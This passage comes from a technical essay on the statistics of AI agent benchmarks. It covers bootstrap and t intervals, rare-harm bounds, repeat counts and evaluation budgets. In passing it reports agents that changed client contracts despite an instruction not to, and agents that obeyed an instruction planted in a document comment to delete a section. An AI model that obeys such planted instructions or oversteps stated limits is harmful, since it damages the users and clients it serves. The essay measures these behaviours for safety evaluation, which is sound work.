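The paper doesn't specify which claim the 0.011 supports, but the other published figures can be used to check. The errors of 0.033 and 0.035 apply to claims about similar tasks, because they include differences in difficulty. The run noise is μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of the task scores, as in the earlier ClawsBench calculations. If each task had 20 runs, run noise alone would give the booking gap a standard error of 0.011. The same calculation reproduces the published error in all five business areas: 0.011 in three,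 0.008 in retail and 0.012 in banking.

The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind this table, so the match isn't proof. But 0.011 would be right for similar tasks only if fine-tuning had helped every booking task equally, making D zero. It clearly did not, since the observed success rate rose on 62 tasks, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 18. The 95 per cent interval for the change excluded zero on 35 tasks, while chance alone would produce about five such tasks.

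The number of such changes gives a rough estimate of the missing standard error. If the observed differences are approximately normal, 35 changes of that size imply a standard deviation of about 21 points across tasks, and so a standard error of about 0.021 for the average gap.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, similar tasks (derived) | 0.048 | −0.001 to 0.187 |
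| Paired, similar tasks (rough estimate) | 0.021 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| As published, probably exactly these tasks | 0.011 | 0.071 to 0.115 |

The data still support an improvement on similar booking tasks, but its size is about half as certain as the published error suggests. A reader who had only the two averages and their errors would have to use the unpaired interval, which just includes zero. Publishing the paired difference with both standard errors, each labelled with the tasks it covers, would keep readers from overestimating the precision or missing the improvement.

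## Intervals from few tasks and for rare unsafe actions

The cluster bootstrap uses the spread of the observed task scores to estimate how much an average would change with different tasks. If the benchmark has only a handful of tasks, that estimate is unreliable and the interval is usually too narrow. If an agent takes no unsafe actions in any run, every task has the same score, and the interval for its unsafe action rate has zero width.

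### Four tasks give 35 distinct resamples

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents with research tasks, such as identifying a crystal from its diffraction pattern. A program scores each run from 0 to 1. The paper sets out the design, with results to follow. The benchmark has four tasks so far, and the team plans to repeat each one three times under every condition. With 11 models, four harnesses, three levels of access to skills and two memory settings, that makes 3,168 runs.

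Dong and colleagues plan to compute 95 per cent intervals by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. They reason that three repeats are too few for a reliable standard error, and that the tasks are the main source of variation. Tasks are the right unit to resample, but four are too few. Ignoring order, there are only 35 ways to draw four tasks from four with replacement, so the 10,000 resamples produce at most 35 different averages. With 20 tasks, there are about 69 billion ways to draw a resample.

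With few tasks, the bootstrap has few distinct resamples, so the ends of the interval are coarse. More seriously, the bootstrap underestimates the variance, because it measures how far the task scores lie from their own average, which is closer to them than the true average is. With n tasks, the bootstrap variance is on average (n − 1)/n times what it should be. This makes the standard error about 13 per cent too small with four tasks and 2.5 per cent too small with 20.

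The bootstrap also makes no allowance for error in the standard error itself. Four tasks can easily have similar scores by luck, which makes the average look more certain than it is. The t distribution corrects for this by replacing the usual 1.96 with a larger multiplier, 3.18 for four tasks and 2.09 for 20:

average ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the task scores, computed with n − 1.

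Suppose four tasks have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.55. The bootstrap interval is 0.30 to 0.80, while the t interval is 0.09 to 1.01. The t interval extends past 1, the highest possible score, because four scores this different give a very imprecise estimate of the average over similar tasks.

The next table gives approximate values for normally distributed task scores.

| Tasks | Distinct resamples | Bootstrap intervals that contain the true average (derived) | Extra width of the t interval (derived) |
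|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 81% | 87% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 22% |
| 20 | 69 billion | 93% | 10% |

For ClawsBench, the correction is small. It would widen Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success interval on OpenClaw from 36–75 to about 35–77.

On SkillBuffBench, the problem is worse for comparisons. If skills raise the score on all four tasks, every resample has a positive average, so the interval must exclude zero however small or noisy the gains are. If skills had no real effect and each measured gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, all four gains would have the same sign 12.5 per cent of the time, so the "95 per cent" interval would exclude zero at least that often. The main results will include two such comparisons for each of 44 pairs of model and harness. At that rate, about 11 of the 88 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

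### Simulations with few clusters

Medical researchers and economists have tested these methods on simulated data, where they know the true value and can measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain it. Flynn and Peters simulated trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment (*Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, 2004). Each arm had 6, 12 or 24 groups of 25 to 100 patients, and the costs were skewed, as medical costs usually are.

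Across the settings, 95 per cent bootstrap intervals had coverage of 86.4 to 93.8 per cent, compared with 93.5 to 94.8 per cent for intervals from clustered standard errors. For the same number of patients, the bootstrap did better with many small groups than with a few large ones. Flynn and Peters concluded that 24 groups per arm is probably the minimum for considering the bootstrap over clustered standard errors. Their bootstrap already adjusted for bias and skew, so those adjustments don't solve the problem.

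Clustered standard errors can fail too. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007; journal version 2008) warns that the usual tests find too many false effects when there are between 5 and 30 clusters. In its simulations, tests designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time could give them 10 per cent of the time. Every ClawsBench metric has between 5 and 30 clusters.

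### The wild bootstrap

Cameron and colleagues brought the false positive rate back to 5 per cent with a different kind of bootstrap, known as the wild bootstrap. For a test of whether skills raise an agent's average score, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gain on each task, averaged over repeats.
2. Toss a coin for each task, and reverse the sign of its gain if the coin lands tails.
3. Divide the average of these new gains by its standard error.
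4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of results at least as far from zero as the real one.

As with the signed-rank test, the p-value for n tasks can't be lower than 2/2^n. With four tasks the minimum is 0.125, so a benchmark needs at least six tasks to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Opinions differ on how well the method works when clusters are few. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, it sometimes works "remarkably well" with very few clusters, but tends to get worse as the clusters become less alike. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review, points out that the only known analysis for a small, fixed number of clusters relies on rather restrictive conditions about how explanatory variables are distributed within each cluster. A plain average of gains has no such variables, so this objection matters less for a benchmark. But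 reversing signs assumes that gains are spread symmetrically around their average, which is seldom true of rare harm.

### Pass/fail results and the hierarchical model

The usual interval, estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 pass/fail questions. The models' true accuracies were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent.

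With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals covered the true value 92.5 per cent of the time. Direct calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 87 per cent with 30 questions, 77 per cent with 10 and 50 per cent with three. Most misses occur when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the interval then has zero width. With 10 questions, these cases account for 18 of the 23 percentage points of misses.

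This also happens with real agents. One benchmark that Bowyer and colleagues examined has 20 tasks, in which agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. For some models the usual interval had zero width, and for others it extended below 0 or above 100 per cent. The ordinary bootstrap had similar problems.

For independent pass/fail results, two easy replacements had close to the right coverage even in small samples. One is the Wilson interval, where p̂ is the observed share of passes, N the number of results and z is 1.96:

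(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N).

The other is Bayesian. It starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and, after S passes, takes the middle 95 per cent of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. Neither is suitable when all the runs of a benchmark are pooled.

For grouped results, Bowyer and colleagues used a hierarchical model. In terms of tasks and runs, it assumes that:

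1. The agent has an overall success rate θ, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a number d that controls how alike the tasks are. The value of d comes from a distribution with an average of 1.
2. Each task's success probability comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, whose average is θ.
3. Each run passes or fails with its task's probability.

If d is large, all tasks have nearly the same success probability. If d is close to zero, the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d).

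To analyse real results, the evaluator generates 10,000 random pairs of θ and d and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of passes on each task. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the weighted θ values.

In the simulations with grouped questions, only the Bayesian method had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, gave coverage that was too low in small samples. This is a weakness of the clustered formula, but the comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same model it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other overall success rates, and coverage stayed close to ideal. In the tests with fixed success rates, though, d still came from the assumed distribution, so they show little about agents whose tasks vary in some other way.

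The evaluator also has to accept a prior, and with few tasks the assumption about d can noticeably affect the interval. A t interval avoids that assumption but can be too wide to be useful. When Bowyer and colleagues compared two models with t intervals, coverage improved, but in the smallest samples the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

### An unsafe action rate of zero

Li and colleagues report an unsafe action rate of "0% [0,0]" in seven of the 33 ClawsBench conditions. The interval has zero width only because all 24 task scores are zero, so every resample also averages zero. It does not rule out harm on similar tasks.

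The data still give an upper limit. If each of m independent observations has a probability p of harm, they are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m.

A higher rate would have produced some harm more than 95 per cent of the time. The limit depends on what counts as an independent observation.

| Independent observations | Upper limit | Assumption |
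|---|---|---|
| 120 runs | 2.5% | Runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks |
| 24 tasks | 12% | Runs of the same task may always agree, so five give no more information than one |

The two limits support different claims. The 2.5 per cent limit applies only to the agent's average on these 24 tasks. It remains valid even if some tasks are riskier than others, because for a given average, uneven risk makes 120 runs without an unsafe action less likely. It still assumes that chance variation is independent from run to run.

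The safe limit for the average over similar tasks is 12 per cent. The worst case is an agent that always does harm on a few kinds of task and never on the rest. The 24 tasks could then include none of the dangerous kinds, and extra repeats would not have helped. The hierarchical model of Bowyer and colleagues gives a limit between these two limits, at about 7 or 8 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption about d, because clean runs contain almost no information about how much the tasks differ.

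These limits are one-sided and put the whole 5 per cent risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95 per cent interval puts only half of it there, which raises the upper limits to 3.0 and 14.2 per cent.

All seven conditions tested agents without skills or the meta prompt, so even the 12 per cent limit doesn't apply to the same models when they have either. With both, Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw had a rate of 23 per cent.

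The bootstrap also works poorly when harm is rare but not absent. Gemini 3.1 Pro on OpenClaw without help had five harmful runs, an unsafe action rate of 4 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 12 per cent. An interval that wide implies that one task produced at least four of the five harmful runs. More than a third of resamples leave that task out, so the lower end of the interval is at or near zero even though the agent did cause harm.

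The upper end is also too low. If one task produced all five harmful runs, the result amounts to one harmful task in 24. The Clopper–Pearson method, which computes an interval directly from binomial probabilities, then gives an interval of 0.1 to 21 per cent.

### Finding out whether a task ever leads to harm

An average of zero can hide risk on individual tasks, and so can a clean record on any one of them. If an agent does harm in one run in ten on a task, five runs of that task are all clean 59 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing harm at least once is

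ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Chance of harm per run | Chance that 5 runs are all clean | Chance that 30 runs are all clean | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 299 |

This is one reason safety metrics need more repeats than success rates. An evaluator measuring success usually wants a rough completion rate, and five runs are enough to distinguish a task the agent nearly always completes from one it nearly always fails. A safety evaluator often needs to distinguish a harm rate of zero from one of 5 or 10 per cent, which five runs can't do. Unsafe actions also had the lowest split-half reliability in the ClawsBench pilot.

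Estimating the average rate takes far fewer repeats. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of harm on each of 24 tasks. With five repeats per task, the average has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points from run noise, so the evaluator will almost certainly notice that the agent is unsafe. But harm will appear on only about ten of the tasks, and a report that listed the other 14 as safe would be wrong, because the agent is just as likely to cause harm on those.

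Another agent might always do harm on two of the 24 tasks and never on the others. Its average rate is 8 per cent, almost the same, but a single run of each task would identify both harmful tasks. So an evaluator can't tell from the average how many repeats are needed to find the dangerous tasks.

Low rates of unsafe actions matter when people use an agent often. An assistant that shares files 1,000 times a day, with a 1 per cent chance each time of exposing something confidential, will expose something about ten times a day. Five test runs of that task would probably show no exposure.

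### Harm on individual ClawsBench tasks

Harm rates on individual tasks in ClawsBench can differ widely. In one safety task, a legal document contains an instruction not to amend client contracts until the clients have been notified. Li and colleagues counted the runs in which each agent changed contracts anyway, pooling all conditions for each combination of model and harness.

Pooling understates the risk for some agents because it includes five runs without help. The four agents in the next table that changed contracts took no unsafe actions without help, so all their violations must have come from the runs with help. The intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method.

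| Model and harness | All runs (published) | Runs with help (derived) | 95% interval for runs with help (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, OpenClaw | 10 of 15 | 10 of 10 | 69 to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 5 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 48 to 100% |
| GLM-5, Claude Code | 4 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 28 to 99% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 2 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 5 to 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |

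For GLM-5 on OpenClaw, a published rate of 67 per cent becomes 100 per cent. Five repeats were enough to show that Opus with full help is dangerous on this task, but GPT-5.4's rate could be almost anything. Sonnet had the best result in the table, with no recorded contract changes, but its true rate could still be one run in five.

Sonnet changed contracts in 3 of 20 runs on Claude Code and 0 of 20 on OpenClaw. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the harness matters, but the evidence is weak. If the two harnesses had the same underlying rate, all three violations would still occur on the same harness 23 per cent of the time.

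Compliance rates show a similar spread on the task where a document comment contains an instruction to delete a section. In runs with skills, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI complied in 9 of 10, while Sonnet and Opus never complied on any harness. GPT-5.4 on Codex complied in 1 of 5, which gives an interval of about 1 to 72 per cent.

Princeton's agent-evaluation project also tests safety with repeated runs, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times in its 2026 study. The project found that the newest models break rules much less often than earlier ones but still make occasional serious mistakes. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The project recommends running identical tasks several times and retesting at regular intervals. Five runs per task are enough to measure a fall in the overall violation rate. But if an agent issues a wrong refund once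 in 100 attempts at a task, an evaluator would need 299 runs of that task for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, about ten times as many as in the ClawsBench pilot.

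## Dividing a fixed budget between tasks and repeats

An evaluator can narrow a confidence interval by adding tasks or by running the existing ones more often. The better choice depends on how much a new task costs compared with another run, and on how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between runs of the same task.

Each run requires model fees and computing time, while a new task mostly takes people's time. Each ClawsBench task needed an instruction, starting data for the services, an isolated environment, a worked solution and a grading program. The cost of building the five imitation services doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so it doesn't affect how to divide the budget between tasks and repeats.

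### The best number of repeats

Let C be the cost of adding a task and c the cost of a run. Then n tasks with k repeats each cost n(C + kc), so a budget B pays for B/(C + kc) tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, the variance is (T + W/k)/n, where T is the between-task variance and W is the run noise. Substituting for n gives

variance = (T + W/k) × (C + kc) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: TC, Wc, kTc and WC/k. The first two don't depend on k. The third grows with k, because money spent on repeats can't buy tasks, and the fourth shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

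k = √(WC/(Tc)) = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. The budget B does not appear, so an evaluator with more money should buy more tasks and leave the number of repeats alone.

The formula comes from survey sampling. *The Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) studies the same trade-off for household surveys, between visiting more places and interviewing more people in each.

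Suppose a task costs as much as 20 runs. In the ClawsBench pilot, single-run reliability was 0.58 for task success, for which the formula gives 3.8, or about 4 repeats. Reliability was 0.35 for unsafe actions, which gives 6.1, or about 6 repeats. These repeat counts make the average as precise as the budget allows, whereas the reliability targets in an earlier section are for individual task scores.

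The next table shows how much wider the interval becomes if the evaluator spends the same budget with a different number of repeats.

| Repeats per task | Task success, ρ = 0.58 (derived) | Unsafe actions, ρ = 0.35 (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 10 | 7% | 2% |
| 30 | 34% | 25% |

Five repeats are close to ideal for both metrics, and anything from 3 to 10 is reasonable, so a rough estimate of ρ is enough. For unsafe actions, the pilot puts ρ between 0.19 and 0.51, which means the best number of repeats could be from 4 to 9. For any ρ in that range, six repeats give an interval at most about 2 per cent wider than the narrowest possible.

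The number of conditions matters more, because an evaluator writes a task once but runs it under every condition. So c should be the total cost of one run under each condition. ClawsBench has 33 conditions. If writing a task cost as much as 20 runs, C/c would be 20/33, and a single run per condition would be best for both metrics. Five repeats are best for task success if writing a task costs about as much as 1,140 runs, and for unsafe actions if it costs about as much as 440.

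### Measured values for programming problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated T and W for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. The models wrote each program in one go instead of working as agents. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for similar problems by 14 per cent for the median model and 23 per cent for the noisiest, compared with a single run.

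By their figures, repeats start to pay once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. That is the point where the formula's k rises above 1, but k has to be a whole number. Going from k to k + 1 repeats narrows the interval only if

C/c > k(k + 1) × ρ/(1 − ρ).

With the same figures, running every problem twice is better than running each once only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. Repeating only some of the problems doesn't lower this threshold.

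Zhou and colleagues also found that the interval widens only slightly when the number of repeats is not ideal. Their five repeats would be ideal if a problem cost as much as about 88 runs. If a problem cost ten times that, five repeats would make the interval only 1.3 per cent wider than the best design would, and if it cost a tenth, 9 per cent wider.

They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly because one run can't separate T from W. When they used a pilot of this size on half the problems to predict the intraclass correlation on the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08. Their values may not carry over to agents, because they set the temperature to 0.3, which limits run noise, and about 80 per cent of the problems gave the same result in all five runs.

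### When unused tasks are free

Often the tasks already exist, and the evaluator can't afford to run them all. C is then close to zero and one run per task is best. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by fixing the total number of runs at B = nk, which gives

variance = T/n + W/B.

The second term is the same for every split, so only using more tasks reduces the variance. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. By the same formula, 400 tasks with one run each would lower it by another 47 per cent.

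The example assumes that T is five times W, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured on GAIA. But with the ClawsBench value of 0.58, 100 tasks still have a 66 per cent advantage over 10. Once the evaluator has used every available task, only repeats can reduce the variance further.

For a ranking of models across many kinds of work, the extra tasks should come from different benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects that this could cut costs by up to 83 per cent.

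### Why comparisons justify more repeats

In a paired comparison of two agents on similar tasks, D replaces T, where D is the variance across tasks of the gap between their success probabilities. If both agents have run noise W, the best number of repeats is

k = √(WC/(Dc)).

In the earlier example with 20 tasks, T and W were both 0.125 and D was 0.025. If adding a task costs as much as 20 runs, the best design has 4 or 5 repeats per task for measuring one agent and 10 for comparing two. If adding a task is free, one run per task is still best.

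*Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, gives an example with real agents. Its table, similar to the one by Bjarnason and colleagues in an earlier section, lists how many tasks are needed to detect a one-point difference between an agent and a retrained version. The comparison takes 4,735 tasks with two runs per task and 1,184 with eight. Each agent makes about 9,470 runs in both designs, so the extra repeats save money only by reducing the number of tasks needed. This calculation assumes that retraining affected every task equally. If the effect varied across tasks, the eight-run design would need more than 1,184 tasks.

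In the study, reusing runs saves far more. To compare a rule for stopping early with letting the agent finish, an evaluator can apply both to the same recorded runs. Most of the random variation then cancels out, so 221 to 554 tasks are enough, depending on the rule.

### The price of five and thirty repeats

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run. The next table applies that price to ClawsBench with all 33 conditions, excluding the cost of writing tasks. The last column is for task success on similar tasks.

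| Design | Runs | Cost of runs (derived) | Interval compared with the first row (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 tasks, 5 repeats | 7,260 | $13,400 | |
| 44 tasks, 30 repeats | 43,560 | $80,200 | 5% narrower |
| 88 tasks, 5 repeats | 14,520 | $26,700 | 29% narrower |
| 264 tasks, 5 repeats | 43,560 | $80,200 | 59% narrower |

Thirty repeats per task cost six times as much as five and barely narrow the interval. Adding about five tasks in the same mix would narrow it as much. Doubling the number of tasks would cost less than thirty repeats if each new task cost less than about $1,200 to write. For unsafe actions, which vary more from run to run, thirty repeats would narrow the interval by 12 per cent, still much less than doubling the tasks would.

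At the same price, Li and colleagues' choice of five runs per task was ideal for measuring task success if a task cost about $2,100 to create, and for measuring unsafe actions if it cost about $820. Both costs are plausible for a task that needs its own data, solution and grader.

These dollar figures are only a rough guide because Kapoor and colleagues averaged over nine benchmarks and nine models, using prices from September 2025. Of those models, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

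Thirty repeats are worth paying for when run noise is the main uncertainty:

- **Diagnosing one task.** For a task with a success probability of 0.5, the margin shrinks from 44 points to 18.
- **Comparing agents on exactly these tasks.** The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 10-point lead over GPT-5.4 would narrow from 3–17 points to about 7–13.
- **Finding rare harm.** Thirty runs of a task usually reveal a one-in-ten risk of harm, while five usually miss it.

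None of these needs thirty repeats in all 33 conditions. Raising one condition from 5 to 30 repeats takes 1,100 extra runs, which cost about $2,000. A paired comparison on similar tasks can also benefit from more repeats. In the example above, with D at 0.025, going from 5 to 30 repeats narrows the interval by 33 per cent, which is slightly more than it would narrow if the number of tasks doubled.

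### Uneven repeats

So far every task has had the same number of repeats. But a task that an agent always passes or always fails adds no run noise, so repeating it is a waste. For a fixed set of tasks and a fixed number of runs, the run noise in the average is smallest when each task's share of the runs is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)),

the standard deviation of a single run. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The evaluator must average within each task first and then across tasks, because pooling the runs would give the repeated tasks extra weight.

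In one of Nguyen's sessions, the coding agent ran each task four times, and run noise gave its total score a standard error of 1.0 points. 93 tasks always gave the same result. Running those only once each would have left enough of the budget to run the other 35 tasks 12 times each, cutting the standard error to about 0.6 points.

A few tasks can produce most of the noise between runs, even when scores aren't just pass or fail. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark covering chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, ran the model Astra Max five times on each of 29 tasks. Four tasks accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between runs. With the same total number of runs, giving those four about four times as many runs each as the others would cut the variance from run noise by about a third.

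Both calculations use hindsight. In practice, an evaluator has to find the noisy tasks first, and a few runs can miss them. A task with a success probability of 0.05 fails eight times in a row 66 per cent of the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than equal repeats. A safer design runs every task a few times, then adds runs for tasks whose first results differ.

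### 111 episodes of robot control

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used uneven repeats to compare ways of letting GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot. The benchmark, RoboDojo, has 42 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The official evaluation runs every task on 50 layouts (starting arrangements of the objects), which makes 2,100 episodes in total.

To find a cheaper set, the team ran all 42 tasks for eight rounds at each of two levels of reasoning effort, with a new layout in each round. A task got four layouts in the new set if it met two conditions:

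1. The agent both succeeded and failed on it during those rounds.
2. Partial success could earn at most 50 points, so that a near miss cost at least half the score.

The 23 tasks that qualified were also the ones whose scores varied most. The other 19 got one layout each, which brought the total to 111 episodes.

| Design | Episodes | Standard deviation of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Every task once | 42 | 4.8 points |
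| Every task three times | 126 | 2.8 points (derived) |
| 23 tasks four times, 19 once | 111 | 2.6 points |
| Every task four times | 168 | 2.4 points |

An even design would need about 145 episodes to match the 111 in the uneven one. The uneven design therefore saves roughly 35 episodes per configuration, but the team used 672 to choose the tasks, so it reduces the total only after about 20 configurations. They tested 19. Most of the saving compared with the official evaluation comes from running far fewer episodes, not from spreading them unevenly. With their default set-up, an episode cost at least $4.94, so a full evaluation would cost about $10,400 and the 111 episodes about $550. Their best configuration cost $12.53 per episode, or about $1,400 for the 111.

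Each episode uses a different layout, so the episodes are not strict repeats, and some of the variation comes from layouts being easier or harder. Scores at the two effort levels had a correlation of 0.84 across the eight rounds, which suggests that layouts matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave every configuration the same layouts so that differences in layout difficulty would largely cancel in comparisons.

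### Choosing and scoring on the same runs

The 2.6 in the table is probably too low, because the team calculated it from the same eight rounds it used to pick the 23 tasks. A task that happened to give steady results in those rounds looks free of noise in both the selection and the calculation. New rounds would give a fairer estimate.

The choice also reflects only the default agent's results. A better agent may occasionally succeed on a task that the default agent always failed, but the set still includes only one layout of that task. Wang and colleagues warn that their set may not rank every new design as the full benchmark would.

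It is worse to use early results both to decide which tasks get more runs and to calculate the score, because this biases the score. Suppose an evaluator reruns only the failed tasks, once each, then averages each task's results. A task with a success probability of 0.5 passes its first run half the time and scores 1. Otherwise, its score is the average of a failure and a second run, which is 0.25 on average. The expected score is therefore 0.625 instead of 0.5.

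Even a rule that treats passes and failures alike can cause bias. Suppose the evaluator runs each task twice, adds three runs if the two results differ, and averages everything. A task with p = 0.8 then scores 0.86 on average, and one with p = 0.2 scores 0.14. Scores move towards the extremes because testing stops when the first two results agree, leaving a score of 0 or 1. Using the first runs only to choose the number of repeats, and scoring a separate set, removes the bias but requires more runs.

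*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing the repeats at random before seeing any results. In its example, a benchmark has 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, and the budget covers 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. The evaluator runs every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, then averages the runs within each task and averages those results across tasks. This gives an unbiased estimate of the score that all 4,400 runs would give.

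The second runs mainly show how far the estimate can be trusted, and do little to improve it. If an agent gives the same result every time, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but the evaluator cannot know this without second runs. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, that is evidence that the unseen runs would change little, which justifies a narrower interval. In a test on recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6 per cent.

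That interval applies only to the planned runs of these tasks. Cheng and colleagues also caution that their guarantee doesn't automatically extend to repeats chosen using earlier results.

### Stopping before the last task

An evaluator who only needs to know which of two agents is better may be able to stop early. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested this by replaying completed results from public leaderboards:

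1. Take two agents and reveal their results task by task, usually in random order.
2. At each stage, resample the revealed tasks and recompute the difference between the agents.
3. Declare a verdict if at most 5 per cent of the resamples contradict it and the revealed tasks include a fair share of every group, such as each code repository. Otherwise, leave the comparison unresolved.
4. Compare the verdict with the one from the full benchmark.

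Huang raised the share of tasks in steps of 5 percentage points. A share counted as enough if at most 5 per cent of verdicts were wrong in either direction, at most 5 per cent came before the groups were covered, and at most 25 per cent of comparisons stayed unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to tell which agent is better | Share needed to tell whether one leads by more than 10 points |
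|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | not reached at 95% | 35% |

The high values came from unresolved comparisons rather than wrong verdicts. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified revealed, the error rate was already within the limit, but 94 per cent of comparisons had no verdict. On SWE-bench Lite, 27 per cent of comparisons still had no verdict with 95 per cent of the tasks revealed.

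Huang's stopping rule is partly responsible. Loosening the requirement for each repository by one task brought SWE-bench Lite within the targets at 75 per cent. The resampling also ignores how few tasks remain. With 285 of 300 tasks revealed, a lead of 16 tasks cannot be overturned because only 15 remain. Yet if the agents' results differ on 100 tasks, slightly more than 5 per cent of resamples would still contradict the verdict.

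Running the cheapest tasks first failed on τ-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5 per cent of the total, but it never covered the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the right proportions. The replay missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark.

Huang's targets also rest on the assumption that the full benchmark ranks agents correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can rank ahead of another by solving one more task, a lead of 0.2 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score on that benchmark typically varies by one or two points between rounds. For closely matched agents, a partial run may therefore need nearly all the tasks to reproduce a ranking that a full rerun could reverse.
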